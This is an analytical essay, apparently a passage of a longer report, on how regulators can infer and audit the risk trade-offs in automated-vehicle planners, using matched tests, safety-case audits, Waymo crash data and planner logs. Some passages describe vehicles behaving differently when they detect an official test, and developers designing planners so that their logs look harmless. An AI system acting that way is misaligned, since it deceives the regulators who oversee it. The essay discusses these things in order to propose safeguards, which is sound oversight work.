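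The UN rules leave more to the manufacturer. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft, describes the safety case as the central part of the draft. A manufacturer could claim in its safety case that the planner never gives an occupant more weight than a pedestrian, but Sidley mentions no duty to include that claim. The guidance now in preparation is unlikely to add such a duty, since GlobalAutoRegs says a draft of it supports the rules "without introducing new obligations".

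### Duties that are hard to check

Some of the legal duties concern what a vehicle tries to do. The European Commission's 2021 draft required a vehicle to "aim at" resuming stable motion after an evasive manoeuvre. Germany objected that nobody can verify an aim, and someone replying in the margin questioned whether the requirement was needed. The final text still requires the vehicle to "aim to" resume stable motion. The UN draft uses the same verb for a more important duty. When a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity", as Sidley quotes it.

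Germany's objection was about stability, but it applies even more strongly to severity. A vehicle designed to make a crash less severe may fail to do so, and another may do so by luck, so one crash reveals little about what a vehicle optimises. Regulators can avoid this problem by specifying a result. For a pedestrian or cyclist who crosses from behind an obstacle, the European Commission requires the vehicle to cut its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h, which a tester can measure with a dummy.

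A second sentence in the 2021 draft, which required the vehicle to avoid a crash if it could do so safely "without causing another one", raised more problems. Navya, the shuttle maker, gave the example of a vehicle that could not avoid a vulnerable road user without risking a collision from behind. It pointed out that the vulnerable person would be harmed more severely, and asked, "How do you evaluate it?" Germany asked how to define "safely" and wanted clear criteria for which accidents a vehicle must avoid.

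Taken literally, the sentence would have excused a shuttle that ran over a fallen cyclist to avoid a dented bumper. The Commission left it out of the final performance requirements, under which the vehicle must instead minimise risks to occupants and other road users. This duty is better, but it doesn't answer Navya, because an evaluator now has to know how the vehicle compares the two harms. The evaluator could test this by repeating the scene with the following vehicle at 30 metres, then 20, then 10, and checking whether the shuttle ever stops braking for the cyclist.

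### Why the weights aren't enough

Suppose three manufacturers disclose the same weights, with risk measured in millionths of a unit of harm and λ set at 0.8 per second. A vehicle from each manufacturer comes up behind the cyclist in the earlier example, where waiting takes 8 seconds and carries a risk of 4.

| Invented vehicle | What else is in the software | Cost of the close pass | Cost of waiting | Choice |
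|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Cyclist's predicted position spreads by 25 cm | 10 | 10.4 | Close pass |
| Q | The spread is 30 cm | Over 100 | 10.4 | Wait |
| R | As P, but with a 1.5 m clearance limit | Not allowed | 10.4 | Wait |

An inspector who read only the weights would treat the three as identical. To predict what they do, the inspector would also need to know the units, the harm model, the prediction model, the constraints, and what the planner does when it can't meet those constraints.

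An approval authority can more easily use a manufacturer's documents to detect a forbidden weighting than to confirm a fair one. If the documents show that an occupant is weighted at 1.5 and a pedestrian at 1, the manufacturer would have to justify this under the European ban on prioritising occupants. Even if the weights are equal, the harm model could still underestimate how badly a collision would injure a pedestrian.

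An inspector could learn more by asking the manufacturer to run the planner on a scene the inspector has chosen and print the costs of every candidate trajectory. For vehicle P, a few lines of the printout would show that a cost difference of 0.4 decided which trajectory the planner chose. An end-to-end network may offer no such printout. Japan raised this problem at the UN forum in October 2026, in a paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The paper says that it is hard to see how these systems decide, to reproduce their behaviour, and to find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposes to identify the issues first, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules.

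### Finding the switching point

A tester can also infer what a vehicle optimises from its behaviour, whatever kind of software it runs. The tester stages the same scene repeatedly, changes one factor, and looks for the point where the vehicle switches from one choice to another. In the cyclist example, the close pass has a penalty of 10, and waiting has a penalty of 4, plus λ for each second of delay.

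| Delay if the vehicle waits | λ = 0.55 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s | Waits (8.4) | Waits (9.6) | Passes (10.4) |
| 10 s | Waits (9.5) | Passes (11) | Passes (12) |
| 12 s | Passes (10.6) | Passes (12.4) | Passes (13.6) |

(The figures in brackets are the cost of waiting.)

If a vehicle waits when the delay is 8 seconds, its λ is below 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. If it passes when the delay is 12 seconds, its λ is above 6 ÷ 12, or 0.5. A third run at 10 seconds shows whether λ is above or below 0.6.

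These values use the tester's estimate of the risks. If the developer's software estimates the difference in risk between passing and waiting at 3 millionths when the true difference is 6 millionths, the λ in its code lies between 0.25 and 0.375. The vehicle imposes the same danger on the cyclist for the same saving of time either way, but the distinction matters to the engineer who has to correct the vehicle, because the fault may lie in the prediction rather than the weight.

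The tester also has to change something the vehicle can take into account. The tester could move the point where the road widens, if the vehicle has the road on its map. But a planner that looks only eight seconds ahead might treat delays of 8 and 12 seconds alike, and the tester would then have to vary something closer, such as the gap between the cyclist and a row of parked cars.

Matched scenes can also test whether the vehicle favours its occupants, but only if the tester chooses them well. In the variant with the tailgating lorry, a planner makes the close pass whether it weights everyone equally or gives its occupant 1.5 times as much weight as anyone else, so the tester can't use this scene to detect the preference.

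Now suppose a longer gap in the oncoming traffic lowers the occupant's risk in the wide pass from 5 to 4 and the oncoming driver's from 3 to 2. The fair planner now makes the wide pass, which totals 9 against 10 for the close pass. The planner that favours its occupant still passes close, because its totals are 10.5 for the close pass and 11 for the wide one. Differences this small are well within the error of any risk model, so a single run could not show which planner a vehicle uses. If the vehicle kept passing close to the cyclist across a series of longer gaps, model error would be a much less plausible explanation.

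A tester cannot avoid risk estimates by running the scene with the vehicle empty and then with a passenger. A fair planner sometimes gives the cyclist less room once someone gets in, because the passenger's risk now counts too, so that change alone does not show favouritism. In the original lorry scene, the wide pass has the lower total risk when nobody is aboard (6 against 9), but the close pass has the lower total with one passenger at equal weight (10 against 11).

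Real vehicles also vary from run to run, because sensors are noisy. Suppose a vehicle passes in 30% of runs when the delay is 8 seconds and in 70% when it is 12. A tester who staged each delay once would have a 49% chance of seeing the vehicle wait at 8 seconds and pass at 12, and a 9% chance of seeing it pass at 8 and wait at 12. Each setting needs dozens of runs, which is slow on a track but quick in simulation.

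European authorities could do much of this already. Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, the authority sets the combinations of speeds, targets and positions for the tests and can request extra scenarios. Simulation may cover scenes that are hard to stage, but it can't replace the required physical tests.

The collision-avoidance tests listed in the regulation don't measure trade-offs between people. They include a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist riding ahead at 15 km/h and a fallen bicycle in the lane, and in each case the vehicle only has to avoid a collision. Two of the tests together do limit how a developer can trade missed hazards against false alarms. The vehicle must avoid a crossing pedestrian even with a ball or a shopping bag nearby, and it must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for a manhole lid or a small branch. A developer therefore can't pass by suppressing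 every doubtful alarm, as Uber's software did for one second, or by braking hard for everything.

### Two objectives, one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that it has no unique answer. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every choice is then equally good, and many less trivial rewards fit as well.

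The cyclist example shows how this could mislead an authority. Suppose that waiting causes four units of discomfort, each with weight κ. One developer sets λ at 0.6 and κ at 0, ignoring comfort. Another sets λ at 0.2 and κ at 1. Both vehicles switch from waiting to passing when the delay reaches 10 seconds.

| Discomfort from waiting | Switching point with λ = 0.6, κ = 0 | Switching point with λ = 0.2, κ = 1 |
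|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 10 s | 10 s |
| 2 units | 10 s | 20 s |

The tester can separate them by changing the discomfort, for instance by having the vehicle approach the cyclist more slowly so that it brakes less. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh proved in 2016 that an observer who can choose the environments can recover a reward as fully as is theoretically possible, with a fairly small number of experiments. Their proof assumes that the observer can change the consequences of actions at will and that the subject acts optimally for its reward. An authority limited by its test track and budget has much less freedom, and a driving policy is rarely optimal.

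It is even harder to infer what a vehicle optimises when the vehicle can make mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that when an agent may be irrational, an observer can't infer its goals from its behaviour alone, even by preferring the simplest explanation. A vehicle that passes a cyclist too closely may give the cyclist's safety too little weight, or it may weight safety properly and misjudge the gap. To tell which, the authority has to examine the vehicle's internal predictions.

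A learned policy may not trade delay against risk at a stable rate. An accident of training could make it wait 10 seconds behind a cyclist before overtaking in daylight, but only 3 seconds at night. A regulator would therefore do better to limit when the vehicle may switch from waiting to overtaking, over a stated range of roads, speeds and light conditions, than to declare what the vehicle optimises.

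### What published comparisons can detect

In the published tests described earlier, the researchers knew each planner's objective and measured the behaviour it produced. An authority needs to do the reverse and infer the objective from the behaviour. The tests are still useful for judging which measurements reveal a difference in objective.

Geisslinger's simulations were a large-scale matched test, because only the planner changed. An authority that counted only total harm would have found almost no difference between the selfish and combined planners, although the selfish one did more than twice as much harm to vulnerable road users.

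Travel speed is not a good clue to what a vehicle optimises either, since Tolksdorf and colleagues' egoistic and collective planners made almost equal progress. An authority can therefore learn little about who bears the risk from a smooth, punctual test drive, and has to record the danger to each person separately.

Before relying on switching points, authorities could run a blind trial. An engineer would set the weights in several research vehicles and keep them secret, and testers would try to infer them from the vehicles' behaviour alone. If the testers couldn't distinguish a vehicle that weighted its occupants double from one that weighted everyone equally, the method would not be ready for approvals.

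### Auditing the safety case

When authorities spot-check a manufacturer's safety argument, the European Commission tells them to establish that the argument is understandable and logical, that the system implements it, and that the validation plan is robust. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle poses no more risk to occupants and other road users than manual driving does, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario.

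The requirement to assess each scenario is useful because a good record on empty roads can't offset a bad one near cyclists. But the regulation defines unreasonable risk by the "overall level" for occupants and other road users together. Suppose human drivers overtaking cyclists injure 10 cyclists and 10 other people over a given distance, while the automated fleet injures 13 cyclists and 4 other people over the same distance. Total injuries fall from 20 to 17, so the manufacturer could claim that the scenario meets the requirement even though more cyclists are hurt. An auditor should ask for the figures by group, although the regulation doesn't require them.

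A separate audit covers the safety management system, the processes a manufacturer uses to keep its vehicles safe. The resulting certificate lasts up to three years, and the manufacturer must arrange periodic independent internal audits, for example every two years. The authority may check at any time, and must withdraw the certificate if it finds a major failing that the manufacturer doesn't fix immediately. A manufacturer that loses the certificate can lose its vehicle approval.

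This audit could reveal how the company set the objective, which tests can't. An auditor could pick one setting, such as the weight on delay, and use the company's records to find out who last changed it, what complaint or target prompted the change, and whether anyone checked the effect on cyclists before release. If nobody did, the auditor has found a weakness without having to decide what the right weight is.

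Much depends on the auditors' expertise. European assessors must know the standards for electronic faults (ISO 26262) and for hazards that arise without a fault (ISO/PAS 21448), and understand the link with cybersecurity. The regulation does not list competence in machine learning or statistics, though an assessor would need both to judge a reward or a crash estimate.

Much of the evidence also comes from the manufacturer. In 2021, CITA asked how an authority could check that a vehicle complies with other countries' traffic rules. The reply in the margin of the European Commission's draft was that physical tests would show basic compliance and the rest would come from proof of validation, "OEM [manufacturer] simulation mostly I guess". According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a UN amendment proposed in June 2026 would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation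 tool, so an auditor could at least see whether, for example, the simulated cyclists ever swerve.

Under the European Commission's 2026 rules for valet parking, a manufacturer's choices can shape a test. The approval authority sets the pass marks, but the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The authority then places an object of that size in the vehicle's path. If the manufacturer specifies a six-year-old child, the listed tests won't show how the vehicle responds to a toddler. To test that, the authority would have to use its power to require additional scenarios.

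### The dispute over the UN approach

Consumer Reports warned the US regulator in February 2026 that a safety case could become "a documentation exercise" without meaningful independent evaluation. It acknowledged that the UN draft provides for regulators to review the file and run confirmatory tests, but was concerned that under American self-certification a company could be the only judge of its own safety case.

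The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported the UN rules but argued that regulating a company's processes sets no minimum level of safety performance. It said the outcome depends on the people involved and their judgement, and that third-party review doesn't remove this subjectivity. It added that outside testers may lack the capacity to assess a system across the full range of complex traffic. It also objected that the simulation rules cover the qualifications of individual staff, and that no benchmark establishes how much validation is enough.

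The industry is right that a well-run company can still build a vehicle that passes cyclists too closely. But this is a reason to add performance tests, and the Alliance itself recommends objective, scenario-based measures. A published set of switching points would be one such measure. It would also partly address the concern about capacity, because staging a pass and measuring the gap takes less expertise than auditing a neural network.

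Independent review means that someone with no stake in the launch date has read the argument, though it can't make every judgement objective. Consumer Reports' case is strongest where no authority approves vehicles before sale. The Alliance is also concerned about confidential business information, but Europe's practice of inspecting sensitive files at the manufacturer's premises addresses most of that concern.

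### When the software changes

An approval describes the software as tested, but a developer may replace that software within weeks. The European Commission therefore requires an identification number for the software relevant to the approval. The manufacturer must change this number when a new version alters the function of a unit "as far as this Regulation is concerned". The manufacturer's update procedures must also comply with UN Regulation No. 156. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group on automated vehicles adopted further amendments on software identification and updates in September 2026.

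Suppose an update raises λ from 0.7 to 0.8. When waiting behind the cyclist would delay it by 8 seconds, the vehicle used to wait but now makes the close pass, which puts the cyclist at greater risk. It still brakes for every dummy on the regulation's list, so the manufacturer could reasonably conclude that nothing relevant to the approval has changed.

The authority could prevent this by keeping a fixed set of matched scenarios and requiring the manufacturer to rerun them in simulation before each release. The manufacturer would report any switching point that had moved by more than an agreed amount, and the authority would repeat a few of the scenarios on a track. The authority should also keep some scenarios secret, so that developers can't tune the software to the whole set.

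The same duty should cover settings that alter behaviour without new code, such as the reward weights that Apple's research policy takes as inputs. European law already addresses part of this problem. Manufacturers must declare any automated driving function present in the vehicle at production, even if they have disabled it, and the function must meet the requirements before anyone uses it. But a new value for an existing setting may not count as a new function.

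### Vehicles that behave differently under test

In the diesel emissions scandal, software in the cars detected the official test and made them pollute less during it than on the road. An automated vehicle has even more information for detecting a test, since it tracks its location and its sensors can distinguish a pedestrian from a dummy on a rail. It might also do better on the track without any deceit, because its developers tested and adjusted it there.

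Unannounced tests are the best safeguard. An authority could hire robotaxis as a customer would, on undisclosed routes, and have cyclists with distance sensors ride there, without staging a dangerous scene. It should use vehicles from normal service, because a manufacturer may supply a specially prepared one. If the vehicles leave cyclists 1.6 metres on the test track but average 1.2 metres on similar streets, the authority has grounds to open the confidential files. When a test requires changes to the system, the European rules call for the manufacturer to document them and ensure that they don't affect the results.

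Assessors also need independence from the companies they assess. A manufacturer in the European Union can choose which national authority to approach, and a testing firm that fails a client may lose the next contract. An authority could reduce this pressure by assigning assessors itself and paying them from a common fee.

Penalties matter most for what tests can't check. The EU's framework law on vehicle approval, Regulation 2018/858, requires member states to penalise false declarations made during approval, and allows fines of up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false safety information, and treats the offence as more serious if someone is killed or badly hurt.

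A penalty for lying works only if the manufacturer's statement is specific enough to be false. On the European form, the manufacturer affirms that its system is "free of unreasonable safety risks", and Navya asked in 2021 what such a statement should contain. A company could sign that statement in good faith about almost any vehicle. It would have to be more careful before signing a statement that its software never gives more weight to an occupant's risk than to a pedestrian's, in an emergency or in ordinary traffic, and that no software release since approval has made the vehicle pass cyclists sooner or closer.

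## Can road data show whether risk has moved onto other people?

Once an automated fleet is in service, an authority can track who gets hurt. If the vehicles protected their occupants at other people's expense, injuries to pedestrians, cyclists or other drivers might rise, or fall by less than injuries to occupants. Only Waymo publishes data covering enough miles for anyone to check this.

### The newest fleet figures

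The UK government cited Waymo's results up to January 2025, when Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo then reported 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer involving cyclists. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles across five US metropolitan areas. Waymo compares its crashes with those average drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas, excluding motorways.

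| Injury crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| A cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| A motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Anyone | about 1,023 | about 182 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals here are calculated from Waymo's crash counts and treat the human benchmark as exact, although it is an estimate. Many injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the benchmark to match. Without that correction, the reductions would be about 89% for pedestrians, 80% for cyclists and 73% for motorcyclists. The benchmark also adjusts for where in each city the cars drive, but not for the time of day.

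Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, checked the overall result with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. This matters a great deal when counting pedestrian crashes, because companies report very slight contacts that human drivers would not. Only 15% of the automated vehicles' crashes with pedestrians met this standard.

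Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% below that of human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), injury crashes were 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The rate of police-reportable crashes was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across each whole urban area, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use most, which may explain part of the difference. IIHS judged the crashes independently but had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

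Some critics think the comparison is too easy, and a Streetsblog USA (2026) headline called the human bar "way too low". The average does include drunk and distracted drivers. We can't calculate a crash rate for the "competent and careful driver" in the same way, because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. But such a driver seems unlikely to beat Waymo's figure, since that would mean injuring pedestrians at less than a thirteenth of the average rate.

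A more serious gap is that Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its vehicle. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reports a complaint that Waymo's cars regularly stop in bike lanes to pick up and drop off passengers. If a cyclist swerves round a stopped robotaxi and another car hits her, Waymo doesn't count the crash. Police data also leave out human-driven vehicles that weren't touched, so the comparison is fair, but it can't detect risk moved onto cyclists in this way.

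### What other operators publish

Other companies release little or no data on driverless mileage, and no national rule requires them to. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies, but nobody can calculate crash rates from these counts without the mileage.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, so it does not need mileage data. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. In rear-end crashes above a set severity, automated vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, whereas for human drivers the two numbers are equal. Without the dominant operator, the figure was 14 per 100, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 45, which is too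 wide to show much about any other company.

The share of injured people who were outside the vehicle can also rise without any risk having moved onto them. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. A robotaxi that spends half its time empty will have fewer injured occupants even if it drives exactly as a person would.

### When everyone gains, but not equally

Suppose that human drivers in a city injure 100 occupants and 100 pedestrians a year, and that an automated fleet covering the same miles injures 10 occupants and 60 pedestrians. Pedestrians' share of the injuries rises from 50% to 86%, even though 40 fewer of them are hurt. The fleet has helped both groups, but it has cut injuries by 90% among occupants and only 40% among pedestrians.

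The draft British principle against a "disproportionate increase in risk" to any group wouldn't object, because no group's risk has increased. I think that is the right result for a rule on whether to allow the fleet at all, since

 a ban would leave 40 more pedestrians injured every year. It is less satisfactory as a rule on how the fleet should drive. If different weights would have produced 15 injured occupants and 40 injured pedestrians, the total would fall from 70 to 55, and the pedestrians have reason to complain about the weights the developer chose.

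The result also depends on total mileage staying the same. If cheap rides doubled the distance driven, the same fleet would injure 120 pedestrians a year, 20 more than before. Risk per mile would still be 40% lower, but a person walking in that city would be in more danger. The draft principle doesn't specify whether to measure risk per mile or by the number of pedestrians injured each year.

In Waymo's data, 13% of injury crashes involve a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, compared with about 20% under the human benchmark. The data show no sign that risk has shifted towards these vulnerable road users, even in relative terms.

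Federal reports don't separate injuries to people in other vehicles from injuries to robotaxi passengers, because they give only the worst injury in each crash. Airbag deployments are a rough substitute. Waymo publishes one rate for crashes in which its own vehicle's airbags deploy and another for crashes in which any vehicle's do. Subtracting the first from the second gives the rate of crashes in which only other vehicles' airbags deployed.

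| Airbags that fired | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the vehicle being measured | 1.06 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Only in another vehicle | 0.55 | 0.24 | 56% |
| In any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |

Both kinds of crash became rarer, but the share that set off airbags only in other vehicles rose from about a third to more than four fifths. Waymo's occupants have therefore gained much more than the people they collide with.

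This probably has more to do with who runs into whom than with how the software weighs lives. In a rear-end crash, the airbags usually fire in the car at the back, and Waymo's cars are seldom at the back. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. If cautious braking had moved danger onto following drivers overall, Waymo's cars should have been rear-ended more often than human drivers were. Some of those following drivers may still have crashed because a Waymo car braked unnecessarily.

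None of these figures rules out a selfish objective. In Geisslinger's simulations, even the selfish planner did far less harm to vulnerable road users than one with no risk term. A fleet with such a planner could compare very well with human drivers and still injure more cyclists than it would if it gave everyone's risk equal weight. A regulator who suspects that the weights are selfish needs to know how the same fleet would perform under different weights, but road data only allow a comparison with human drivers.

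### How many miles a death rate needs

Deaths are much rarer than injuries. If a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is

e^(−rn)

The probability of no deaths in n miles, at a rate of r deaths per mile, falls to 5% when rn is about 3. If a fleet has no deaths in n miles, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its rate is below 3/n. The US average is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Pedestrians make up a little under a fifth of those deaths and cyclists about 3%, which gives the approximate rates below.

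| Deaths | US rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a single one |
|---|---|---|
| All road users | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Pedestrians | 0.2 | 1.5 billion |
| Cyclists | 0.033 | 9 billion |

These distances would show only that the fleet is no worse than average. One death would raise the first distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The national average includes rural roads and motorways, so a fair test in cities would need a different rate.

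Waymo's 271.3 million miles almost reach the first threshold, but the company says it can't yet draw statistical conclusions about deaths. It counts deaths under "serious injury or worse", a category in which it has had 3 crashes, against about 58 expected. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman says a billion miles are needed. Waymo's growth has shortened the time it needs to drive such distances. When it was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average driver. At its spring 2026 pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach the pedestrian threshold in roughly six years and the cyclist threshold in more than 40.

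An authority can't wait that long before it allows any vehicles on the road. Developers usually start with a small fleet and expand it if nothing alarming happens. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) cites an argument that this gradual expansion is inevitable, along with a statistical method for limiting the risk at each step. The method would protect pedestrians better if the authority set a separate risk limit for them.

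Even injuries are too rare to reveal what a software update has done. Waymo's nine cyclist crashes in 271.3 million miles imply about 1.7 in a quarter when its vehicles drive 50 million miles. If an update doubled the danger to cyclists, and the authority investigated whenever it saw five or more such crashes in a quarter, it would have about a 25% chance of noticing the change in the first quarter. It would also have about a 3% chance of a false alarm in any quarter when the danger hadn't changed. The annual total would still be far below the human benchmark, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal the problem either.

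### What the records reveal after one crash

If an automated vehicle hits a cyclist while overtaking, an investigator wants to know why it didn't wait, but the records that authorities now require don't show this.

| Source | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| European list of recorded events | Emergency manoeuvres, collisions, software version | The trajectories the planner rejected, and their costs |
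| UN recorder for automated lane keeping | Times when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision | How the system chose its path |
| US incident reports | A written account, the worst injury, speed and movement before the crash | Miles driven, the number of people hurt, the planner's alternatives |
| British annual review | The whole fleet's performance against the safety principles | Its measures, which the government has yet to settle |

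The European and UN recorders were designed mainly to establish what the system was doing and when. After a collision with a cyclist, for example, they could show that the vehicle began emergency braking 0.8 seconds before impact. But the decision that mattered was the planner's choice to overtake several seconds earlier, which may have involved no emergency manoeuvre.

American reports also include a description of the crash, but the company writes it. Jang used a large language model to classify which vehicle struck the other, based on these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle, but the model's classification matched in only seven. Jang attributes this to the way operators frame events. Nearly 18% of the crashes in which an airbag fired also looked too minor to report to the police, because the description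 never mentioned the airbag.

In June 2025, NHTSA also stopped requiring companies to report almost any physical contact and set a threshold closer to the one for human drivers. That makes comparisons easier but removes some of the minor contacts that might have given early warning. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sought approval to continue the scheme for three years with "streamlined" requirements and a sharper focus on information critical to safety. Further trimming would help less than requiring companies to report driverless miles by city and each person's injuries, including whether that person was in the automated vehicle, in another vehicle or on foot. IIHS warns that the present system can't support continuous monitoring as fleets grow. Its three researchers had to remove redundant records, which cut 1,692 reports to 977 incidents, and then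 read the written accounts to find the 736 usable crashes.

British ministers will be able to require data from companies, and must publish their conclusions every year. The UK government admits that problems at some police forces have made local collision figures unreliable, which is a problem because the first fleets will operate in only a few places. The annual report could partly avoid this by using measures that don't depend on the police.

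### Counting near misses

Near misses are the obvious data to use because they happen so often. Suppose a fleet passes cyclists a million times a week and leaves them less than 1.5 m in 2% of cases. If an update raises that to 2.2%, the weekly count goes from 20,000 to 22,000. Chance alone would rarely move the count by more than a few hundred, so the authority would notice within a week. Many companies release software to part of a fleet first, which would let the authority compare the old and new versions on the same streets.

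Near misses are only a proxy for injuries, though, and a closer pass isn't always more dangerous. A vehicle that passes a cyclist at 1.4 m and 15 mph may be safer than one that passes at 1.6 m and 40 mph. Researchers would need to check which measures, such as clearance adjusted for speed or the time left before a collision, predict who gets hurt. A vehicle that fails to detect a cyclist also won't log a close pass, but roadside cameras, or distance sensors on a sample of bicycles, would catch some of these cases.

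### Logging the options a planner rejected

To learn why a vehicle made a close pass, an investigator would need to know the alternatives it considered. Two crashes could look identical from outside but have different causes. If the log shows that the planner estimated the cyclist's risk at 8 millionths of a unit of harm and passed anyway to save eight seconds, that points to the weight it gave to delay. If it estimated her risk at 0.1 millionths, that points to a prediction error.

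Recording a planner's scores takes little storage. A planner that scores 500 trajectories ten times a second, with ten numbers for each, produces about 200 kilobytes a second, or 6 megabytes for the 30 seconds around a crash. But a log triggered only by crashes would miss ordinary driving, where most of the trade-offs occur. The vehicle should also save a random sample of uneventful encounters, perhaps one in every thousand times it passes a cyclist.

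Developers could reasonably object that full logs would reveal how their planners work. A regulator could instead ask only for the estimated risk to each person under the chosen trajectory and under the safest alternative, and the time saved. Anyone with enough of these entries could estimate how much a planner increases a cyclist's risk to save a given amount of time. A company may regard that figure as a trade secret, but cyclists bear its consequences, so confidential access for the regulator would be a fair compromise.

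Such a log would also create evidence for lawsuits, which gives developers a reason to make it look harmless. They could do this by designing the planner to generate few cautious alternatives, so that the log seldom shows it rejecting one. The authority could guard against this by adding its own trajectories to a sample of logged scenes and having the manufacturer's software score them.

Privacy is easier to protect when the log contains only positions, speeds and types of road user. Exact times and places can still identify a passenger's trip, so public releases should give only totals. Protecting privacy is harder with end-to-end networks, because they may have no list of rejected trajectories to save. An investigator would have to replay the original sensor data through the same software version and see what changes when, for example, a cyclist is moved half a metre further out. That requires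 keeping video of people who never agreed to be filmed. Deleting most of the video within days, and letting only investigators open the rest, would limit the intrusion without losing the evidence.
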